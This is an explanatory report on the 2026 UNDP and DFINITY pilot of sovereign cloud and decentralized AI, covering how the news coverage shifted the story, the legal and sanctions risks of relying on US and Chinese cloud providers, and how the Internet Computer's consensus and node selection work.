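# The UN pilot programme on alternatives to US cloud and AI providers (UNDP and DFINITY, 2026)

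## What did the UN announce in August 2026?

On 25 August 2026 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the DFINITY Foundation announced a partnership to try out "sovereign cloud" and "decentralized AI" with governments, UN country offices and civil society groups. UNDP is the UN agency that works on poverty, inequality and climate in about 170 countries and territories. DFINITY is a Swiss non-profit that develops the Internet Computer, a network of independently run machines that jointly host software and data. *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants* (Sabin, 2026), published by the news site Axios the same day, reported that UNDP planned to choose five countries for the first pilots within about a month. Sabin wrote that the aim was to help governments build AI-powered software without relying "solely" on US-based cloud providers. About four hours later, the Russian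 state outlet Sputnik published *UN to Launch Program to Reduce Countries' Reliance on US AI Technologies* (2026), a short item based on the Axios article.

UNDP announced either a fairly modest trial of one supplier's technology in five countries or an effort to move countries off American AI, which would be a large political step. Which one it was depends on a few words in the announcement and on the difference between hosting software and running an AI model, which the news coverage mostly glossed over.

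### The partners

UNDP runs its side of the partnership through its Alternative Finance Lab, or AltFinLab. In *UNDP Alternative Finance Lab (AltFinLab)*, a profile on the UN Office for South-South Cooperation's website, the lab describes itself as an "internal startup" that has worked out of UNDP's Istanbul Regional Hub since 2016. It began by finding new ways to pay for development work, including crowdfunding, and then moved into blockchain. A blockchain is a record that many independently run computers keep jointly, so that no single computer can rewrite it unnoticed. UNDP's *Alternative Finance Lab*, the lab's own page, lists 50 blockchain use cases and pilots, and $17 million that non-profits have raised through crowdfunding.

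That history explains why a finance lab is testing cloud computing. The Internet Computer comes from the blockchain industry and has its own token, ICP. DFINITY is one of several blockchain and AI organisations that already supply expertise to AltFinLab's programmes, along with the foundations behind the Cardano and Stellar networks. UNDP had also already worked with DFINITY on a 2024 project for small businesses in Cambodia, for which UNDP expected the foundation to build and test a platform for digital credentials.

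DFINITY says its work began in 2016, and it employs engineers and cryptographers in Zurich and San Francisco. Although it is a non-profit, it is not a neutral party, because the pilots are meant to test technology that it develops and promotes.

### Cloud, residency and sovereignty

A health ministry that wants every public hospital to look up patients' records in one shared system needs computers to run the program and store the records. It could buy the machines and hire people to look after them, or it could rent from a cloud company. A cloud company owns buildings full of computers, and its customers pay to run their software and keep their data there, over the internet. When a nurse opens a record, her request travels to the company's machine, where the program finds the record and sends it back to her screen. A hyperscaler is a very large cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services,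 Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which are American, or Alibaba Cloud, which is Chinese.

Renting is often cheaper and easier than keeping machines in the basement, but it divides control. The ministry still decides which nurses may log in, while the company holds the machines and can switch them off.

One response is data residency, the requirement that data stay on machines inside the country. DFINITY made such a promise in its agreement with Pakistan earlier in the year, under which "sensitive data remains in-country" (DFINITY Foundation, 2026). But residency doesn't settle whose laws apply to the data. A large American cloud provider can meet the requirement by opening a data centre in the capital and keeping hospital records there, while still answering to courts and agencies in the United States.

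Sovereign cloud is cloud computing meant to give a chosen state or institution control over where its data is stored, who can access it and who can shut the service down. For the health ministry, this would mean that no outside company could read the records or shut the system down without the ministry's consent. How much control a buyer actually gets varies considerably because suppliers use the term differently. It may mean a hyperscaler's data centre with local staff, or machines that the state itself owns. DFINITY's standard is demanding. It requires "genuinely sovereign infrastructure and sovereign software", according to Tech.eu's *Beyond the hyperscale cloud* (2026), an article on the foundation's vision. A foreign company's data centre with local staff would probably fail that standard. However, this is a supplier's definition, and DFINITY says that its own product meets it.

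All of this concerns hosting, which means keeping a program and its data on a machine and answering requests. Running an AI model is a separate job. If the ministry also wants software to flag suspicious shadows on chest scans, it needs a trained model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers, and a machine powerful enough to run each scan through it, usually one with specialised chips. Engineers call running the model inference, to distinguish it from training, which happens earlier and is much more expensive.

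Hosting and inference can happen in different places and under different owners. The ministry might keep its record system on machines it fully controls, but have that system send a copy of each scan abroad to a model on an American company's servers. If the company cut off access, the hospitals would keep their records but could no longer use the model to read scans. The ministry would have an alternative to a US cloud provider, but it would still depend on US AI as much as before.

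"Decentralized AI" is the vaguest of the terms. It could mean that the AI model runs on a network of independently operated machines, or that only an application that uses the model runs there, while the model runs elsewhere. UNDP defines neither this term nor "sovereign cloud" in its announcement.

### What UNDP committed itself to

In its release, UNDP (2026) describes a partnership "to explore the deployment" of the two technologies for "public-purpose digital transformation". Similar verbs, such as pilot, test and co-design, appear throughout. The release gives no budget or timetable, and it does not specify which countries are involved or how many. It does not present the United States, China, the hyperscalers or any maker of AI models as a problem to solve. Its closest references to dependence are the phrase "locally governed digital environments" and a line from DFINITY's founder about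 keeping control with the institutions that the cloud serves.

What the release does contain is a plan for three workstreams:

- UNDP's country offices are to pilot sovereign cloud, AI-assisted software development and decentralized AI on problems in their own programmes, by way of the SDG Blockchain Accelerator, an AltFinLab scheme that matches UN teams with technology partners.
- Civil society organisations are to build up their skills and test applications of their own through UNDP's Future of Work Academy.
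- Governments and public institutions are to help design "pilot frameworks" for decentralized AI and cloud, suited to their own priorities, through the Government Blockchain Academy.

The first workstream builds on AltFinLab's existing Accelerator, which had opened applications for its third edition two days before the announcement. UNDP (2026) gave that edition a track called "decentralized AI & cloud" alongside the usual one for blockchain. The academy for governments is also older than the partnership. UNDP (2025) had announced it in September 2025 with the Exponential Science Foundation, to train public officials in blockchain and AI and help them use the technologies. It opened in El Salvador, the Dominican Republic and Argentina in October 2026. Much of the August plan therefore consists of adding DFINITY's tools to programmes that AltFinLab was already running or preparing.

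The two tools are Cloud Engines and Caffeine. A Cloud Engine is a private section of the Internet Computer, and its owner chooses which machines run it. Caffeine is an AI service that builds and updates applications from requests in plain language.

UNDP quotes three people. Robert Opp, its Chief Digital Officer, talks about helping countries "understand, test, and responsibly adopt" new technologies. Robert Pasicko, who co-founded and leads AltFinLab, calls the collaboration an opportunity to explore how decentralized AI and cloud can be applied to real development problems, with safeguards at the centre. Dominic Williams, DFINITY's founder and chief scientist, goes much further, saying that the technology makes installing and maintaining complex software about as simple as installing a phone app, so that institutions without large technical teams can set up their own sovereign services.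 UNDP gives no evidence for this claim, and neither UNDP official repeats it.

The release went out again on 8 September through the newswire Business Wire. The German finance site FinanzNachrichten carried that version as *UNDP and DFINITY Foundation Collaborate on Exploring Sovereign Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), with the same headline and subheading as in August. The September release does not announce a second agreement.

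### How the story changed in the retelling

Nearly everything that made the announcement newsworthy came from Sabin's article: the five countries, the worry about American companies, and the example of the medical scans. Sabin had interviewed Pasicko and Williams. Here is how the main claims compare across the three texts.

| Claim | UNDP's release | Sabin for Axios | Sputnik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To explore sovereign cloud and decentralized AI | To build AI-powered software without relying "solely" on US-based cloud providers | To reduce reliance on US AI (headline); on US and Chinese technologies (text) |
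| Countries | No number | Five, probably in Latin America, Africa and Asia | Five, probably in the same regions |
| Medical scans | Not mentioned | AI could analyse scans from roughly 200,000 patients | "DFINITY's AI technology" could analyse data from 200,000 patients |
| What the pilots are to establish | Lessons on how to deploy the technology responsibly | Where decentralized AI and cloud make sense, and where they don't | Where AI is appropriate, and where it is not |

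Not relying "solely" on a US provider is a weaker claim than reducing reliance on US providers. A country that ran ninety-nine systems on Amazon's machines and one on DFINITY's would not be relying solely on a US provider, even if it bought more from Amazon every year. "Reduce reliance" would mean that American suppliers end up with a smaller role, and UNDP does not say anywhere in the release that this will happen.

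Sputnik's headline also replaced Sabin's "cloud providers" with "AI technologies". This is the bigger departure from the Axios article because, as the hospital example illustrates, a ministry can change its host and keep its American model. Sabin does not say whose model would read the 200,000 patients' scans. Sputnik assumed it would be DFINITY's, which makes the project sound like a replacement for American AI. The Axios article does not support that reading.

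Sputnik's headline left out China, so someone who saw only the headline would think that the UN had singled out the United States. The article's first sentence refers to "US and Chinese technologies", in line with what Sabin had said. Sabin had mentioned hyperscalers in both countries and the risk that relying on them would expose users to the data rules and surveillance of the companies' home countries.

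Sputnik had some basis for the American angle. Pasicko told Sabin of hearing more often from member states that were worried about where the data behind AI applications was stored and about their reliance on US tech giants. Williams warned of what would happen to a country if someone could "flick a kill switch" on its cloud and its AI. Axios also titled the web page "UN agency looks beyond Big Tech for AI", which blurs cloud and AI in much the same way. But these remarks carry less weight than a UNDP policy. Williams was speaking for the supplier. Pasicko was passing on the concerns of governments, and Sabin paraphrases the remarks, so the exact words are unknown.

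The accounts in the last row of the table differ on what the pilots will test. According to Sabin, they will help UNDP work out where decentralized AI and cloud infrastructure "actually make sense". That would test a particular way of hosting and running software, and the natural comparison is with an ordinary cloud contract. According to Sputnik, the pilots will determine which areas suit AI and which do not. The difference would matter if the scan-reading pilot went badly because DFINITY's network proved slow or expensive. By Sabin's description, this would be a useful result, and the ministry might run the same model on a hyperscaler the next month, but by Sputnik's it would look like evidence that AI has no place in radiology.

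UNDP's own wording differs from both. The partners expect lessons on *how* public institutions can deploy the technology responsibly, which more or less implies that they should deploy it. The more open question of where the technology is worth using at all appears only in the Axios article. That is a better question for a pilot, and it would be reassuring to see it in UNDP's document too.

Sputnik, which retold the story, belongs to Rossiya Segodnya, a news agency wholly owned by the Russian state. According to State Media Monitor's *Rossiya Segodnya*, federal subsidies pay for almost all of the agency's work, the Russian president appoints and dismisses its director general, and its founding decree tasks it with covering Russian state policy for audiences abroad. The Council of the European Union suspended Sputnik's broadcasting in the EU in March 2022. EU Neighbours East reported that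 the Council described the outlet as under the "permanent direct or indirect control" of the Russian authorities. A headline in which the UN turns against American technology is obviously useful to an outlet with that mandate.

But Sputnik's ownership may explain less than one would think, because a franchise of a business magazine made the same slip. Entrepreneur Middle East's *UN Agency Explores Alternatives to Major Cloud Providers*, another rewrite of the Axios article, changed "without relying solely" on US-based cloud providers to "reducing their dependence" on them. People tend to lose words like "solely" when they paraphrase in a hurry. The article does keep cloud as its subject, and it keeps the purpose of the pilots, which is to find out where decentralized infrastructure helps governments and where traditional technology may remain the better option. Sputnik itself made the jump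 from cloud to AI and dropped China from the headline, and it is impossible to tell from a single short item whether it did so from haste or policy.

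## Why do governments worry about foreign cloud and AI providers?

The governments that raised concerns with Pasicko may have been worried about different things. A foreign state might obtain their citizens' data, someone abroad might shut down their systems, or a supplier might raise its prices once leaving had become too difficult. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. For example, a health ministry could encrypt its patient records so that no foreign official could read them, but still lose access to them if someone abroad shut down the servers.

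Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together hold 70% of the European cloud market, according to Philippe Latombe, who chairs a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. He gave the figure in May 2026 before questioning all three companies under oath. The record of that hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), shows fairly well what they will and won't promise. Google put its share of the French market at under 10%, behind AWS, Microsoft and the French companies Orange Business and OVH. AWS also estimated that the cloud accounts for only a fifth of the computing that public and private organisations do, so many governments have probably yet to choose a cloud provider for most of their computing.

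### How a foreign state could obtain the data

The US Congress' *CLOUD Act* (2018), the law at the centre of the argument, grew out of a dispute over a customer's emails, which US investigators wanted and Microsoft kept in Ireland. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, the Supreme Court was about to decide whether a US warrant covered data held abroad when Congress settled the question by passing the Act. It requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose customer data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether that data is inside or outside the United States.

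If a ministry stores hospital records with an American company, an investigator can obtain them by serving a warrant on the company in the United States, even if the data centre is in the ministry's own capital. The company must hand over the records if its engineers can retrieve them. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) therefore treats control rather than location as the deciding factor. If the company had only sold the ministry the machines and could not access them, it would have nothing to hand over.

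Investigators still need legal authority under the US Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. They can get the contents of a customer's files from a cloud company without telling the customer if a judge issues a warrant, which requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. If they notify the customer, which they can sometimes delay, the statute also allows them to use a subpoena, or a court order that requires "specific and articulable facts" and is easier to get than a warrant. In practice, the large providers have insisted on warrants for content since *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 federal appeals court ruling. Investigators need only a subpoena to get names, addresses, connection times and payment details, and nobody has to tell the customer.

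A provider that thinks the order conflicts with foreign law has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow it. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The judge then weighs the interests of both countries, the penalties the provider might face abroad, and whether investigators could get the evidence in a less damaging way. Meanwhile, the provider normally has to preserve the data but does not have to hand it over.

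A foreign government counts as "qualifying" only if it has an executive agreement on data access in force with the United States and gives providers similar rights under its own law. The United Kingdom and Australia signed the first two such agreements. Without an agreement, the provider has to rely on comity, the older principle that courts give some weight to other countries' laws. Most countries that might join UNDP's pilots probably have no such agreement.

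China's equivalent law is broader and much less specific. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. The article does not mention a judge, a suspected crime or any way for a company to object. A ministry that moved its records from Amazon to Alibaba Cloud to avoid American courts would replace a fairly well-defined risk with a vague one.

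This comparison makes the United States look somewhat better than it should, because the CLOUD Act deals with criminal evidence. The closer American match is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A court approves the programme's rules but not each target. Latombe also asked the three companies about this law. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google replied that US rules prevented the company from giving details, and that its public reports contain only vague ranges, such as 0 to 500.

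### What the companies hand over

On 10 June 2025 (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025), a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, then head of legal and public affairs at Microsoft France. The senators asked about data that Microsoft holds through UGAP, the central purchasing body for French schools, town halls and other public offices, and whether he could guarantee that it would never go to the US government without the explicit consent of the French authorities. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that Carniaux could not guarantee this under oath and added that the situation had never arisen. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes him as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

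The answer was not legally new, since any company under American jurisdiction would have to give it. The exchange drew attention mainly because someone had now said it under oath. A year later, deputies in the Assemblée nationale returned to the question. Their rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, repeatedly asked the companies whether they would have to hand over data once a judge had upheld the request and all appeals had failed. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, talked about contesting requests in court and offered a written reply. AWS called the question hypothetical. Chatelain concluded that failing to answer a yes-or-no question three times was itself an answer. Only Google's representative said plainly that his company obeys judges in the countries where it operates.

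Williams makes the same point against his competitors. People tell him that Google's contracts stop it from giving customer data to the authorities. He replies in Tech.eu that contracts can't override legislation, so the CLOUD Act takes precedence over any clause that conflicts with it. He is right, and the testimony in Paris supports him. A provider's promise to contest every order is useful, but it doesn't protect the data if the judge upholds the order.

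De Bilbao testified that Microsoft had never disclosed data from a European public administration, and that for private companies there had been one case in three years. Arnaud David of AWS said that AWS had never responded to a request by giving the US government data belonging to a company or government outside the United States. Latombe didn't see how the companies could count so exactly when some of the requests are secret. He added that if the figures were right, the CLOUD Act and the surveillance law would serve no purpose.

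The figures come from the companies, but their witnesses gave them under oath, and they probably show that American prosecutors rarely seek foreign ministries' files through a cloud company. They provide much less evidence about intelligence collection. Microsoft's statement also covers only European administrations, so it offers limited reassurance to a ministry in Africa.

Governments that object to the CLOUD Act tend to want similar powers for their own police. In 2023 the European Union adopted a regulation that lets a member state's authorities order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever the data is stored, as de Bilbao reminded the deputies. Google receives nearly 15,000 requests a year from French authorities and answers about 80% of them.

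Encryption protects data better than a contract does because it limits what the company can hand over. It scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the health ministry keeps the keys itself, a company under court order can produce only the scrambled version. Microsoft told the deputies that it cannot supply a customer's data in that situation. AWS says that Nitro, the security system in its servers, prevents its own staff from accessing customers' data. AWS also lets customers leave their keys with an outside firm, such as the French defence company Thales, which matters because AWS may still control a key that it manages.

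A program usually has to decrypt data to work on it. The ministry can keep an archive of old X-rays encrypted, but when it wants an AI model to look for shadows on them, the machine running the model needs readable images. Confidential computing, which Microsoft also offers, deals with this by decrypting data only inside a sealed part of the processor that the cloud company's staff cannot inspect. The ministry still has to trust the processor's designer, but that requires less trust than relying on the whole cloud company.

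### Who can cut the service

Encryption doesn't help if the service stops. Williams told Sabin that a kill switch would make a country "grind to a halt". No documented case comes close to this. Microsoft customers lost access in two well-known cases, one involving a single official and the other a single company.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to the Swiss provider Proton Mail. Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never ceased or suspended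 its services to the ICC.

These two accounts are compatible, since Khan lost his email while the court kept its contract. But Microsoft's wording leaves out who disconnected him. In February 2026 its UK head of corporate affairs, Hugh Milward, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that the ICC, not Microsoft, had made the decision (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later withdrew this claim, apologising for an "inaccuracy" and asking Parliament to correct the evidence, according to a summary from the technology site The Register in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. The withdrawal makes the court staff's version more likely than it looked in 2025, but doesn't prove it.

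US sanctions law can cut people off from American technology without a hidden kill switch. Once the US government sanctions someone, every American company has to work out for itself what it may still do for that person. According to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, companies that get it wrong risk a fine of $1 million, and the people responsible risk up to twenty years in prison. Because the terms of the sanctions are broad, a cautious legal department may cut off more than the law requires, which the same article calls overcompliance.

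By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's officials, including the French judge Nicolas Guillou. When Latombe asked in May 2026 whether Guillou could open a Gmail account, even as a private person, Google's representative said he could not.

The court kept working. Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer who studies its use of technology, told JusticeInfo that the sanctions had slowed the prosecutor's office in the first few months but had not stopped its investigations. Reuters reported that Trump was considering sanctions on the whole court, which Thorne expected would halt its work. That would be the closest case yet to Williams's scenario. The court has begun replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, a German open-source package, and staff reportedly made backup copies of evidence in case Microsoft had to withdraw.

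The second case began on 18 July 2025, when the European Union, rather than Washington, sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its retail fuel stations, according to S&P Global. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within days, and Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. In a statement carried by PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), the company said it could no longer access its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full.

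Microsoft soon restored the service, and Nayara then dropped its case, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. The refinery cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

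Microsoft, an American company, was applying European sanctions law when it cut off Nayara, a business in India. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, and the quick return of service suggests that the law may not have clearly required the suspension. For a government in Asia or Africa, this is arguably the more worrying case, because it shows that a global supplier can cut off local customers over a dispute in any jurisdiction where it has a lot to lose. However, a local court got involved and service was restored within days.

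De Bilbao told the deputies that the probability of a kill switch was extremely low or even non-existent, because a company that does business in 180 countries and is investing heavily in Europe would destroy its own business by using one. This is a good argument that Microsoft wouldn't want to use a kill switch, but a weaker one about what it would do under government orders, which is the concern raised by the ICC case. Fortune quotes a pledge by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to contest "promptly and vigorously" any government's order to suspend the company's European cloud operations. AWS promises to do everything it can to keep services running, and Google promises customers access to its code if it has to interrupt service. Google's representative admitted that customers would need engineers capable of running that code.

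### The hyperscalers' own sovereign clouds

All three companies now sell, or supply technology for, products meant to address these worries. The products differ mainly in who operates the machines, and the CLOUD Act's control test also depends on this.

| Offering | Who runs it | Could US law reach the data? | What if the American company withdraws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | An AWS organisation inside the EU, with European staff | Probably, since Amazon owns it, though encryption limits what AWS can read | A copy of the source code is in Europe, and AWS promises twelve months' notice |
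| S3NS, on Google technology | Thales; Google has an observer's seat with no vote or veto | Much harder, since Google does not run it | French certification requires a plan for carrying on without the supplier |
| Bleu, on Microsoft technology | A French company set up by Orange and Capgemini | Much harder, since Microsoft has no stake or operational control | Bleu has its own continuity plans |
| Disconnected systems, such as Azure Local | The customer, in its own building | Not through the supplier, if it has no connection | The system keeps running, but needs another source of updates and support |

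S3NS obtained SecNumCloud, the French security agency's certificate for sensitive data, in December 2025, and Bleu was still waiting for it in May 2026. Google's representative told the Assemblée nationale that the company itself could never qualify because it is American by nationality and capital. AWS launched its European cloud in January 2026 with data centres in Germany. AWS cited a Dutch justice ministry study, which rated the events that might interrupt the service as improbable.

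Williams doubts all of this. He argues that software from an American company remains under US law wherever the data is, and that a system government employees can log in to is not really "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks. Both objections go too far. The CLOUD Act applies to providers that hold or control data, and writing software does not by itself give a company control over what others store with it. An air gap is meant to keep the supplier out, and it can do this even if hundreds of civil servants have passwords. Williams is right that a hacker could get in through one stolen password, but that is true of any system that people use, presumably including DFINITY's.

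His argument about the remaining dependence is stronger. Bleu and S3NS need new versions of American software, and a system without security updates becomes more dangerous every month. Microsoft's two accounts of Azure Local also don't quite match. Its technology director in France described a system entirely disconnected from Microsoft's platform, while Milward told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that it could run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload".

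For the countries UNDP has in mind, availability may matter more than any of these distinctions. S3NS took five years, with a large defence company building it and an experienced national security agency checking it. The AWS cloud is for Europe. A ministry in a poorer country can perhaps buy a disconnected system, but it will then have to maintain the system itself, which renting was partly meant to avoid. This leaves room for a supplier like DFINITY, if its design does keep control with the customer.

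### The price of staying and the cost of leaving

The third risk, more ordinary than a kill switch, is that a provider can raise its prices once a ministry depends on it. A ministry might build its record system around one company's database, train its staff on that company's tools and sign a three-year contract. If the company raises the price at renewal, moving would mean rewriting programs, copying years of records and retraining everybody, so the ministry pays any increase that costs less than the move.

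One French organisation's head of IT testified that a new Microsoft contract cost 20% more than the previous one for the same services, and that Microsoft had asked him to keep quiet about it. Chatelain put this to de Bilbao, who said that Microsoft publishes its prices, that it last raised them generally in 2023, by 11%, because of the exchange rate, and that it cut them by about 7.6% in February 2026. AWS says it has cut prices 161 times since it began. One anonymous contract is too little evidence to judge how common such increases are, and customers may be unable to switch providers even when list prices fall.

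In a 2023 opinion, the French competition authority examined how customers get stuck with one cloud provider. It criticised unclear prices, large free credits that draw in start-ups, and licences that make some software more expensive to run on a rival's cloud. The large cloud providers disagree about such licences. Google filed a complaint against Microsoft with the European Commission, then withdrew it at the Commission's suggestion. AWS also calls restrictive software licences unfair. MLex reports that Microsoft has urged Britain's competition regulator not to single out its business software for tighter rules, arguing that it faces strong competition.

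Cloud companies used to charge customers for moving their data out, but Google and AWS told the deputies that they no longer charge customers who leave. Google says it led this change, and EU legislation that took effect in September 2025 also pushed companies to make it. A government outside the EU can't rely on that legislation, so it would benefit from having free exit written into its contract. Customers who leave still have to pay as much as before to rewrite their programs.

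Governments can leave these providers, though, and France has both an early and a late example. According to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, an account of the inquiry's final report, the French gendarmerie began moving to free software in the 2000s and now has Microsoft Office on under 2% of its workstations. The national health data platform chose Microsoft, a decision the inquiry called a failure on every count. It chose the French provider Scaleway only in 2026, according to a witness at another hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu*. The inquiry estimates that French public bodies spend about €1.5 billion a year on software from outside Europe.

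### Whether leaving would be safer

The large providers' best argument is about security. Julien Lépine of AWS told the deputies that in February 2022, within hours of the Russian invasion, his company had helped Ukraine's government to secure more than ten petabytes of data from 42 public authorities, so that it no longer depended on data centres that missiles could destroy. Microsoft said that it had also helped move Ukrainian data and services to data centres elsewhere in Europe. Keeping everything inside the country was dangerous for Ukraine, so a government that insists on strict data residency should at least consider the risk of attack by a neighbour as well as the risk of orders from US courts.

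Scale also helps against hackers. AWS says it blocked over 300 million ransomware attempts in 2025, and a health ministry with a handful of system administrators cannot match its security staff. But large providers also attract more attackers. Siddiqui reports in *US lawmakers grill Microsoft president over China ties, hacks* that hackers with alleged links to China broke into Microsoft's systems and read 60,000 US State Department emails, and that a Russian-linked group spied on the emails of Microsoft's senior staff. The State Department is richer and better defended than any ministry likely to join the pilots, yet it could do very little about the weakness at its supplier that exposed its emails.

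## How does DFINITY's cloud work, and what does it protect?

To avoid dependence on a single supplier, DFINITY spreads each application over several machines with different owners. The application keeps working correctly even if some of those owners fail, cheat or are ordered to shut it down. Before signing a contract, a government can easily calculate how many owners the application can lose. Spreading the application also spreads its data, so adding machines makes the service harder to stop but gives more people a chance to read the data.

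Software on the Internet Computer runs in canisters, each of which holds a program and its data. A node is a machine in the network, and the company or person who runs it is a node provider. Nodes work in groups called subnets, and every node in a subnet runs the same canisters and stores the same data. According to the network's website, Internet Computer (2026), there are about 50 subnets, typically with 13 to 40 nodes each.

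### One request, step by step

Suppose the health ministry runs a register of free intensive-care beds on a subnet of 13 nodes. One bed is left in the capital, and nurses at two hospitals try to reserve it within the same second.

On a single server, whichever request arrives first gets the bed. With 13 machines in 13 buildings, one nurse's request may arrive first at some machines and second at others. If each machine handled requests in the order it received them, some copies of the register would give the bed to one hospital and some to the other. The machines therefore have to agree on the order before they run any requests, which they do using the consensus protocol.

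The Internet Computer's documentation page *Consensus* describes a procedure that runs in rounds. In each round, the protocol ranks the nodes at random, and the top-ranked node proposes a block, which is an ordered batch of requests. If that node is down or slow, the next one proposes a block after a short wait. The other nodes check the block and sign it if it is valid. Once at least two thirds of the nodes have signed, the block is "notarized".

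A second vote is needed because on a slow network two different blocks can both reach this stage in the same round. A node votes to finalize a block only if it supported no other block in that round. Once two thirds of the nodes have voted to finalize a block, the order becomes permanent. The whole process takes about one second. A database on a single machine would usually be much faster, but a nurse reserving a bed will hardly notice the delay.

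Each node then runs the canister's code on the requests in the block. Because the nodes start from the same data and process the requests in the same order, they reach the same result: the first nurse gets the bed and the second is refused. If a provider has tampered with his node to favour one hospital, its result won't match the others, and the other nodes will disregard it.

Finally, the subnet signs the answer. Its private key only ever exists in pieces, one on each node. Each node signs with its piece, and when enough nodes have signed the same answer, their partial signatures combine into one complete signature. This is called threshold signing. The threshold, or the number of nodes that must sign, has to be higher than the number of faulty nodes the subnet tolerates, or those nodes could sign false answers by themselves. The nurse's computer needs only the subnet's public key to check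 the signature, as Internet Computer's *Subnet Keys and Subnet Signatures* explains, so she doesn't need to trust the machine that delivered the answer.

The signature proves that the subnet computed the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. If the ministry's developer made a mistake that lets two patients book one bed, all 13 nodes will run the faulty code and the subnet will sign the double booking.

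Simple lookups change nothing, so a single node can usually answer them without a vote. If developers want users to be able to verify lookups too, the canister must certify its data with the subnet's key, a feature that appears in Internet Computer's *Concepts*. Verification may not matter much for a register of beds, but it probably should for a patient's drug allergies.

### How many nodes can fail

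A node counts as faulty if it has crashed, lost its connection or started sending false information. Computer scientists call the last of these a Byzantine fault. A subnet of n = 3f + 1 nodes keeps working correctly with up to f nodes faulty in any of these ways, and needs 2f + 1 nodes to proceed.

The rule follows from two requirements. First, the subnet must be able to proceed when f nodes don't respond, so it can require responses from at most 3f + 1 − f = 2f + 1 nodes. Second, it must not make two conflicting decisions. Any two groups of 2f + 1 nodes share at least (2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 members. At most f of those are faulty, so at least one is honest, and an honest node won't vote to finalize one block after supporting another.

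A network of four nodes can tolerate one faulty or malicious node (f = 1) and requires three nodes to agree. Any two groups of three share at least two nodes, so at least one shared node works correctly. A network of 13 nodes can tolerate four faulty or malicious nodes (f = 4) and requires nine to agree. Any two groups of nine share at least five nodes, so they also have at least one correctly working node in common.

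| Nodes in the subnet (n) | Faulty nodes it tolerates (f) | Nodes it needs to proceed (2f + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 13 | 4 | 9 |
| 40 | 13 | 27 |

DFINITY's researchers published the protocol in 2022 at PODC, an academic conference on distributed computing, and a source outside DFINITY also supports the fault rule. *Consensus by Dfinity* (Nayak, 2022) compares the protocol with an earlier DFINITY one, which tolerated any number of faulty nodes below half but assumed that messages always arrive within a known time. The current protocol tolerates only just under a third but can handle late messages. Nayak notes that each limit is the best possible under its assumptions. This seems a sensible trade-off for a country with an unreliable undersea cable. If the cable fails, the register may stop for a while, but it won't split into two conflicting versions.

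The rule doesn't address how likely it is that more than f nodes fail together. Thirteen nodes in one city can all lose power at the same time. The nodes also all run the same operating system, which Internet Computer's *Node infrastructure* describes as a requirement for getting identical results. A serious bug in that system could bring down every node at once, however many there are.

### Choosing the machines

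The ministry probably wouldn't want its records on a public subnet, where it has no say over who runs the nodes. It could instead use a cloud engine, which is a private subnet for one owner. According to Internet Computer's *Cloud engines* (2026), the owner picks nodes from a marketplace, filtering them by jurisdiction, hardware and uptime record. The owner also decides where the nodes are located, how to divide them among providers, and how many of them hold and run each canister.

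Internet Computer's *Cloud Engines*, a page on the network's dashboard, lists five classes of machine, from "Nano", with 2 virtual processors and 100 GB of storage, to "Dense", with 64 processors and 4 TB. Adding nodes to an engine doesn't increase its storage, because each node holds a full copy of the data. If the roughly 200,000 patients in Sabin's example had one 20 MB X-ray each, the images would take up 4 TB. They would fill a node of the largest class, and a four-node engine would need four such nodes. A canister holds tens of gigabytes, so the developers would also have to divide the images among about a hundred canisters.

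The owner can also add, remove or move nodes while the applications keep running. Williams told Tech.eu that an organisation could start on Amazon's machines and later move to Google's without going offline. New nodes join the engine and copy its data before the old ones leave. If this works as he describes, it deals with part of the lock-in problem. A ministry that dislikes its host's new prices could change host without rewriting its programs, although they would still be written for DFINITY's platform.

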